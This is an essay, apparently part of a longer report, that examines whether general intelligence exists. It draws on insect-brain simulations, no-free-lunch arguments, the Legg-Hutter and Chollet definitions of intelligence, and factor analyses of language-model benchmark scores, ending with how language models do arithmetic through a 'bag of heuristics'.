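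Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 how hard this can be. They used neuroscientists' methods to study a simulation of a simple early home-computer microprocessor that included every transistor. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other video games. These transistors did basic operations that the game happened to need, though a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were specific to *Donkey Kong*. The methods revealed little about how the chip processes information.

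A perfect copy would still be extremely useful, though more as an ideal laboratory animal than as a theory. Shiu and colleagues silenced 200 simulated neurons one by one at eight levels of sugar stimulation, which would take years in living flies. With a perfect copy, a researcher could also record from every neuron at once and replay the same moment with a single change.

Some behaviour may also have no short explanation, because it results from thousands of small evolved adjustments. A working copy might then be the best understanding anyone could get. Path integration shows that at least some insect behaviour does have a short explanation. The same few lines of arithmetic explain how an ant gets home and why an ant on stilts walks too far, without any reference to neurons.

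### One algorithm or many?

Whether a brain runs one algorithm or many depends on the level of description. Every neuron in Shiu's model follows the same rule, so in that sense one algorithm runs the whole brain. At Marr's algorithmic level, the compass and the mushroom bodies do very different things because their neurons connect differently. The same ambiguity affects the proposal that all of the mammalian cortex performs one basic operation, since small patches of tissue that share an operation could still combine to run many different algorithms.

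Like working memory, vector addition is a narrow operation with many uses. Lyu and colleagues point out that the central complex has hundreds more cells of the kind they studied, which could convert other angles from the fly's point of view to the world's. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that flies following an odour plume store its direction. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes neurons that steer by comparing the current heading with a goal direction, which could be a nest, a smell or a migration route. The mushroom bodies accept an enormous range of odours but do only one kind of learning with them. Neither vector addition nor this kind of learning is a general problem-solver, but a fly that used both could handle many situations that neither could handle alone.

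Whole-brain simulations can't yet show whether a fly has anything more general than this, because the most realistic ones don't learn. A revealing experiment would be to teach a simulated fly that a new odour means food, let it follow the odour along a winding route, and then move it to one side before it heads back. Eon's fly would fail this test because it couldn't learn that the odour means food.

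## Do mathematical results rule out a general intelligence?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun thinks that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because people can't remember enough possible moves.

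Hassabis answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also amazed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

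In this dispute, universal intelligence means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn any computable task, given unlimited resources. A capacity can work on many unrelated problems, especially new ones, without meeting either standard.

### The case that humans are specialists

LeCun and three colleagues gave a fuller argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that calling humans general is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do. Evolution tuned humans for survival, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, though computers mastered chess before walking. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult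 to write a program that plays much better.

They reply to Hassabis that humans are not general in either sense. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, a person has limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

The chess example shows that human performance has limits, but it is weak evidence about the range of things people can learn. Someone who can learn chess, plumbing and medicine moderately well has a broad ability, even if a machine outperforms them at all three.

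Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialists. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument holds if the tasks have nothing in common. But suppose that each of ten tasks takes 10 units of effort to learn, and that 8 of those units go towards learning something all ten share, such as recognising objects. Ten specialists would need 100 units in total, while one generalist would need 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but point out that tasks can also interfere with one another. How much a generalist loses therefore depends on what the tasks are, not just on how many there are.

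They add that planning is intractable in the worst case, so a system restricted to a few kinds of environment can avoid problems that would defeat a general planner. But a general planner doesn't have to solve the worst cases. It could solve the manageable problems in many fields and fail on the rest, as people do.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Their main mathematical argument is the "no free lunch" theorem, which exists in several versions. David Wolpert's 1996 version, which concerns learning from examples, shows that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen.

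To see why, suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each with a label of 0 or 1. Each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them is called a function. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, the copier, guesses that C has the same label as B. Another, the contrarian, guesses that C has the opposite label from B.

| Labels of A, B, C | Copier's guess for C | Copier | Contrarian |
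|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right for four of the eight functions. No other rule could do better, because once the labels of A and B are known, exactly two functions remain, and they give C different labels. If a learner has seen m of n inputs, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain. For any unseen input, half of these functions give the label 0 and half give 1, so every guess is right for half of them.

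The theorem does not support specialists over generalists, because a specialist also scores 50 per cent on average if all functions are equally likely. In that case nobody can learn anything, since the labels already seen carry no information about the others. The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds without inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data to others. It does not determine how many real problems one set of assumptions can cover.

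### The world is not a random draw

The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Suppose that in the example above, the functions 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 each turn up a quarter of the time, and the other six share the remaining half equally. The copier is then right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian one-third. The copier still fails on as many functions as before, but those functions now turn up less often.

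Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply more precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. But almost all possible data can't be compressed much. A random string of bits, however long, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being compressible by 21 bits or more. Real datasets are different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in most of those they tried.

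They then looked for the same preference for simplicity in the learners. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel per column. These images have no meaningful shapes, yet networks designed for computer vision still learned to predict the labels well. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complex, and this preference was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained versions of GPT-2 tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

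Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are not directly relevant to building real systems, and that one flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can solve a wide range of problems. The experiments with tables support this well, because networks designed for images also did well on tables. The results show that a broad learner is possible, but not how much less accurate it is than the best specialist.

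### The price of being general

In 2017, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, wrote an essay against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. The essay cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. It also argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

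Yudkowsky compared rules for predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

It starts at 50 per cent, and after four heads and no tails it gives heads a probability of 5/6. To see what this flexibility costs, suppose that a rule receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) for each flip, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. Always predicting 50 per cent costs exactly 1 point per flip. The penalties for 100 flips are:

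| Heads in 100 flips | Always 50% | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 100 | 84 | 87 |
| 7 | 100 | 179 | 41 |
| 50 | 100 | 117 | 103 |

Laplace's rule scores 3 points worse than the specialist on the specialist's own coin, but 138 points better on a coin that nearly always lands tails. It also scores 3 points worse than blind guessing on a fair coin, so the no-free-lunch principle still holds, but the rule loses little by being general.

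Laplace's rule isn't fully general either. It can't detect that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, which a person would soon notice. Solomonoff induction is at the far end of Yudkowsky's ordering. It uses every program that could have produced the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. It would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can generate, but no real computer can carry it out.

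Yudkowsky answered the point about the octopus by saying that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, because humans solve a much broader problem. Chollet had also doubted that a human brain could control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky accepted that the part of the brain that controls movement may be too specialised for this, but he expected that people could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

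The coin example is a good answer to the claim that the theorem forbids general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that a general method always needs little data, because a coin has only one unknown number. A rule that also allowed for thousands of other patterns would need more data to choose between them.

Chollet (2019) was more careful about the theorem in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, noting that it assumes a uniform distribution of problems, which does not describe our universe. As Goldfeder and colleagues point out, Chollet still held that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The g factor can't show that human intelligence would work on every task in the universe, because intelligence tests include only tasks that humans can do.

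### Computable in principle, learnable in a lifetime

Hassabis's argument relies on a different mathematical idea, Turing completeness. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a system is Turing-complete if it could run any program that a Turing machine can. A person with endless paper and patience is Turing-complete, since they could follow any program's instructions by hand.

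Togelius objects in *Copernican revolutions of the mind* (2021) that this ignores what human minds are like. Nobody can remember millions of arbitrary symbols, and if the symbols are in filing cabinets, the person and the cabinets are doing the task together. The person would also die before finishing many ordinary computations. Someone who carried out one instruction a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion, which a processor running a billion instructions a second would finish in two and a half seconds.

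Learning is harder still, because the learner has to find the right program as well as run it. Suppose a rule sorts objects by 40 yes-or-no features and has no pattern. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations of features, and the only way to learn the rule is to see the answer for each one. At one a second, that would take about 35,000 years. A faster brain would not help, because the learner lacks examples. Hassabis did include data among the conditions, but that condition is so demanding that Turing-completeness is almost no guide to what anyone can learn.

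Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that this argument doesn't make humans general in practice, but their standard is too strict. With 60 yes-or-no features, storing a typical rule would take about 10¹⁸ bits, far more than any laptop has, so a laptop can also represent only a tiny fraction of the possible rules. Almost all the rules it can't represent have no pattern and are of no use to anyone. If failing to learn them makes a mind specialised, then every finite mind is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a human from an octopus.

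Whether tools count matters more. Togelius considers only what the mind can do unaided, while Hassabis and Yudkowsky also give people credit for the machines they invent. Humans look much more general if tools count, because a person who can't factorise a large number can write a program that does.

### A score for every possible agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any agent at all, whether human, animal or machine. Their measure is the agent's average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

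Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
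| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. The no-free-lunch theorem applies when every problem counts equally, so it doesn't apply under this weighting.

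The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that applies Solomonoff induction to choosing actions, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score, since much of the human brain is set up for human senses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered the measure as a definition and left practical tests for later.

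Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible, on the grounds that no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. But the weights sum to at most 1, so a finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the score. An agent could concentrate on those and ignore the infinitely many others.

The more serious difficulty is that the weights depend on the programming language, because a program's length is defined relative to a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. If one machine needs 10 bits to describe environment X and 13 to describe Y, then X counts eight times as much as Y. If those lengths are reversed on a second machine, Y counts eight times as much as X. An agent that succeeds only in X will therefore rank above one that succeeds only in Y if the first machine is used, and below it if the second is used.

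Mathematicians usually consider this choice harmless. One machine can run another's programs using a translator, so switching machines changes every length by at most the length of the translator. A predictor therefore makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the data corrects its initial bias. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that agents that act have no such guarantee.

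Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. They built a reference machine that gives the most weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed course, such as doing nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. An AIXI that uses this machine initially assigns a high probability to losing all future reward if it deviates. It therefore never deviates, and so never gets the evidence that would correct this mistaken estimate.

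It follows that AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights, and that any computable course of action, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum for some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but no one has found a principle for choosing a natural one. A rigged machine can be quite similar to an ordinary one, so requiring similarity doesn't rule it out. For example, a machine that makes AIXI follow the fixed course until its expected reward falls to one in a thousand can still run ordinary programs with only about ten extra bits. So the formula gives an exact meaning to "a wide range of environments" only after someone has decided which environments are simple.

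Some critics reject the preference for simple environments too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to using Occam's razor to justify the definition. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth will do better there than AIXI. AIXI would be dangerous in a car while it was learning to drive, for example, although a self-driving system would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving.

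### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019) instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He measures this by how much skill the system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from anything it had met before.

Chollet thinks skill alone shows very little about a system's intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in the solution or by supplying so much training data that the system has nearly always seen something similar. In principle, a program could play any video game well just by looking up the most similar situation in a large enough table.

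Chollet's example of skill gained through massive training is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

The lookup table exposes a weakness in Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by storing enough of AIXI's actions in a table. That table would have near-perfect universal intelligence without learning anything. Under Chollet's definition, it would have no intelligence, which fits better with the usual idea that intelligence involves handling new problems.

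Chollet's definition still needs someone to choose the tasks. No learner acquires any skill at unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all possible functions, so a measure of learning efficiency depends on its range of tasks as much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on its reference machine. Chollet openly chose human-like tasks and thinks researchers should compare AI with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest version of the test that grew out of this definition, counts how many actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may only measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. But accuracy alone can hide large differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

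Goldfeder and colleagues say their proposal is closest to Chollet's. They want AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They object to calling this general, and to using humans as the benchmark. But a system that could learn all of that would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, so their disagreement with Hassabis is largely about the word "general".

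### One algorithm, or many joined together?

People still disagree about how a broad learner would work inside. The LessWrong essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* sets out two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, a single efficient algorithm, not composed of narrower ones, can handle real-world problems. Under the ensemble hypothesis, a single general algorithm either doesn't exist or is hopelessly inefficient, and broad ability comes from combining many narrow optimisers, each good at one kind of problem.

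The essay classes AIXI as an ensemble. AIXI has a short definition, but it works by considering every possible program.

The hypotheses differ on whether improvement in one subject should transfer to others. If one algorithm does all the predicting, improving it should improve predictions about everything from weather to share prices. If separate optimisers predict different things, getting better at one subject need not help with any other. The essay favours the ensemble hypothesis for humans, mainly because the brain has specialised regions and develops new specialised circuits with practice.

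The essay also tries to connect this evidence to the no-free-lunch theorem. It suggests that evolution would probably have found a compact design if the world had enough structure for one algorithm to exploit everywhere, so the human brain's lack of such a design is some evidence that the theorem still limits us in practice. This inference is weak, as the essay partly acknowledges, because evolution builds on what already exists and may have had no way to reach a compact design.

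A commenter on the essay pointed out that how much structure the world has is a separate question from how many algorithms it requires. Suppose you are searching for high ground. If the landscape is a single broad hill covered in random bumps, the bumps limit how well anyone can do, but one simple method finds the top of the hill. If it is a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes, there is plenty of structure to exploit, but you have to find each spike separately. A highly ordered world could therefore still favour specialists.

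The commenter also thought two hypotheses were too few. A mind might use one process for everything, have a fixed set of specialised processes, or create new specialised processes as needed. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mainly about the third kind of mind. That makes it much less opposed to general intelligence than it appears, because whatever creates the specialised processes is itself a general mechanism. Improving that mechanism would help a mind learn new subjects faster without making it better at those it already knew, so a lack of transfer between existing skills would not show that the mechanism was missing.

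Goldblum and colleagues' calculations suggest that a general method for choosing specialised models could work. Suppose a program tries 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and keeps the best one. There is a more than 99 per cent chance that the chosen model's error rate on new examples of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. Choosing a specialised model therefore takes little data, though trying 100 million of them would take an enormous amount of computing.

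John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He concluded that there can be no master algorithm, and that intelligence grows by adding "idiot savants", programs that are brilliant in one area and useless elsewhere. Combining them is difficult because something has to decide when to use each one, translate between them and settle conflicts. Tooby felt such a conflict halfway up a cliff, when terror of falling competed with the need to climb to safety.

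The law is exactly true if all functions are equally likely, because every gain on one function then comes with an equal loss on another. In a world with patterns, the losses can fall on problems that hardly ever arise. Laplace's rule, for example, predicts heavily biased coins well and loses only very slightly on fair ones. Tooby gives no reason why the trade-off should be severe in practice, and AI has since moved towards more general methods. Goldblum and colleagues describe how a few general neural-network designs have replaced separate methods for images, language and other data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that some of these networks send each input to specialised parts, so they may still contain specialists.

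*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) had already described a general mind made of specialised parts, and drew on Tooby's work with Cosmides. But the parts Yudkowsky describes mostly specialise in internal jobs, such as forming concepts, whereas Tooby's specialise in subjects, such as contagion or facial expressions. Yudkowsky compares the internal parts to the heart, which is needed for chasing prey but isn't specialised for it. Losing the contagion program would make someone worse at avoiding disease, but losing the ability to form concepts would damage their thinking about everything.

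On this view, a mind can be generally intelligent even if none of its parts is. Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He thought neural networks could learn many kinds of task but were not complete minds. Large language models have since gained very broad abilities from a fairly simple training method, which counts against his pessimism about simple methods. Their success doesn't show that the trained networks are simple, because a simple method can build a complicated system with many specialised parts.

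## Do AI systems have one general ability or many separate skills?

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini should be easier to study than mice or people. Researchers can give thousands of them the same tests, record what happens inside them, and retrain copies of one model in different ways. The tests are called benchmarks, and most are large sets of questions with known answers. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, researchers can calculate a general factor for AI in the same way they calculate g in people.

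### From three factors to one

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as abilities in comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The language modelling factor came from tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which is the first thing developers train a language model to do. Andrew Conway, who helped to develop process overlap theory, worked on the study.

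*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample and found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public website. Many were near-copies, because anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and upload the result. They removed models that were too similar, which left 591, with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. According to Krakauer, the general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. That implies an average correlation between tests of roughly 0.65, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give for human tests.

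Gignac and Szodorai had proposed elsewhere that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to this pattern of correlations, though most people use it to mean human-level ability. By that definition, a group of weak models could have general intelligence if the models that did better on one test also tended to do better on the others. Ilić and Gignac chose the broader term "artificial general ability" for their factor because they were unsure whether it was intelligence. A high score may reflect only what a model has been taught, as a school mark often does.

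The general factor has since appeared in newer models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The researchers see this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

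To measure something different, they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. Overall scores correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices were almost unrelated to that average (a correlation of 0.09). With only ten models, the true correlation for the picture version could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this is only weak evidence that, as with the magpies' social task, the choice of tests can make a general factor look stronger.

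The number of factors also depends on the format of the tests. Burnell's next-word tasks use a different kind of score from the other tasks, which alone may make them form a separate group. *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for rating how much of each ability a question demands, attributes the conflict between three-factor and one-factor results to inadequate test batteries. Psychologists took decades to assemble a suitable range of tests for people, and AI systems may need a different range.

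### Is the general factor just the size of the model?

Bigger models, meaning those with more parameters (the values adjusted during training), tend to do better on almost everything. If a factor analysis doesn't account for size, the factor it finds may simply reflect size. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this happened in Ilić and Gignac's analysis. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

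Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, working out dates and tracking objects as people swap them. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. A standard factor analysis produced five factors, with one dominant factor accounting for 72 per cent of the variance that the five explained together. A curve based on model size explained 47 per cent of the differences in models' scores on the dominant factor.

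Kearns then tried a revised model of the scores. It included size as an influence on every ability, and it related ability to scores by an S-shaped curve, because scores can't go above 100 per cent and rarely fall below the level of guessing. Three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the explained variance. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers logic and common sense, and the third covers tasks with many steps, which only the largest models do well. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

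The results support a weaker conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it split the variance in nearly the same way (41, 37 and 14 per cent). The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in the hierarchy of human abilities. The new model predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a rival method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

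A simpler check is to remove the effect of model size from each task's scores and correlate what is left. When Kearns did this, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62 to 49 per cent. Size explains a good part of the general factor, but the remaining correlations are still about as strong as those between human tests.

Even if network size fully explained the general factor in AI test scores, the factor would still describe a real difference between systems, as size does between cars. A bigger network can store more facts and learn more procedures of every kind, so it may do better at both law and chemistry without using any one mechanism for both.

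### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found similar correlations among harder and more varied benchmarks. Its *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings from different benchmarks. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category. Epoch combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability, and a model's score on that index predicts its scores on individual benchmarks well.

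Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores that the index misses. The first principal component explains about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights. A second component is borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

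Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This could make the data look more regular than they are, since it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests will have similar scores on others.

Epoch describes two possible worlds that could produce these scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it make their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Similarly, a carmaker improves both the engine and the brakes by spending money on each.

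Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding and agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if training in one field improved performance in others. But neither observation rules out a large shared ability. A developer might, for example, buy specialised data to gain a small advantage over a rival whose models have the same general ability.

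### Did the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer asks how the general factor has changed over time, using data on 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing because developers publish results on different benchmarks for different models. Only 19 models have scores for all five tests in the core battery, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

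For those 19 models, the first principal component explains 90 per cent of the variance. Some of that variance reflects progress over time, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 on every test. To remove this effect, Krakauer drew a straight line through each test's scores over time and measured how far each model was above or below the line. The first component then explained 77 per cent of the variance, and all ten correlations between tests were still positive, averaging 0.71.

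The 77 per cent is a better estimate, but removing the trend over time does not remove the effect of size. Krakauer's data include the small, medium and large versions of Claude 3. The large version beats the small one on almost any test, and correcting for date cannot remove that difference because Anthropic announced all three on the same day.

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four of the five tests. The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out their working at length before they answer.

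| Period | Models | Share taken by first component | Average share if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | about 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | about 45% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | about 50% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | about 60% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. In the second period, every laboratory was training larger networks on more text, so abilities rose together. Later, some laboratories specialised in reasoning, code or tool use, and the abilities began to diverge. In the last period, a second component seems to distinguish models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a lot.

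The explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to support it. As with the pigeons, a small sample inflates the first component, and the right-hand column of the table shows roughly what chance would produce. A figure of 64 per cent, barely above the 60 expected by chance, is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm the second component.

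The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is based on a comparison of eight models with seven. With seven models, a correlation of 0.73, the average in the third period, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging six such correlations reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but not enough to be confident that anything changed. The tests were also getting too easy. Once most models score above 90 per cent on school arithmetic, the remaining differences are largely due to luck or mistakes in the answer key, and differences due to luck do not correlate across tests. A general factor can therefore appear to weaken because the tests no longer distinguish well between the models' abilities.

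Another reason Krakauer gives for thinking that the structure is changing is that adding a single model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer calls this "the great rotation", but an angle that small leaves the weights on the tests almost the same, since the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994.

The other is a set of trade-offs that appear once the first component is subtracted. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between tests are negative, and Krakauer infers that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself makes most of them negative. The five tests have nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores. Some scores must then be above the average and others below it. If the leftover differences were pure noise, the average correlation between five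 tests would be −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

How the correlation varies across pairs of tests is more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. This looks like the hierarchy of human abilities, in which similar tests share something beyond the general factor.

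### Why AI models make poor subjects

Psychologists usually try to test people who are independent of one another. AI models are not independent, and Krakauer lists several reasons why this inflates the correlations.

Progress over time is the most obvious reason that scores on different tests can correlate without a shared ability. Suppose models take two tests, and their scores are unrelated among models released in the same year. On both tests, the average rises from 40 to 60 to 80 over three years, with a standard deviation of 5 within each year. Pooling the three years gives a correlation of 0.91 between the tests, even though a model's score on one test doesn't help predict how it will compare with other models from its year on the other. In a real case, one of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost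 any test.

Models also learn from much of the same text. A developer who collects more of it, or cleans it better, improves a model's knowledge of both history and programming. Developers know which benchmarks customers will compare, and can train models for those tests. Test questions and answers also sometimes leak into the training data. A model that has seen the answers to many tests will do well on all of them, and a factor analysis can't distinguish those memorised answers from ability.

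The choice of models matters just as much. Nearly all of these studies include only general-purpose models. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes GPN-Star, a model for analysing genomes that outperformed one nearly 200 times its size but can't write an essay. If researchers added many such specialised models to the sample, and genome tests to the battery, the correlations would fall sharply. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

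More reliable measurement also makes the correlations higher in AI models than in animals. One of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used has 10,042 questions, so a model's score hardly depends on luck. A lemur's score from a few attempts at a puzzle box is far noisier. The higher average correlation in AI models (0.6 or 0.7, compared with 0.185 in animals) therefore doesn't show that AI systems are more general.

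The correlation claim is still true of AI models, but these problems make it poor evidence about how any one model works. Researchers can study that more directly by examining what happens inside the model.

### How a language model does arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a general procedure, since the method taught in schools works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several language models answer simple arithmetic problems. They found that most of the computation happens in a small proportion of the artificial neurons, each of which follows a narrow rule of thumb. For example, one neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number in the question leaves a certain remainder after division.

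None of these rules can do arithmetic alone, but together they can pick out an answer. For 226 − 68, if one neuron supports every answer from 150 to 160 and another supports every answer ending in 8, only 158 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons for particular rules and found that accuracy fell most on the questions to which those rules applied. They called the set of rules a "bag of heuristics". This explanation of arithmetic resembles the ensemble hypothesis, under which broad ability comes from many narrow procedures.

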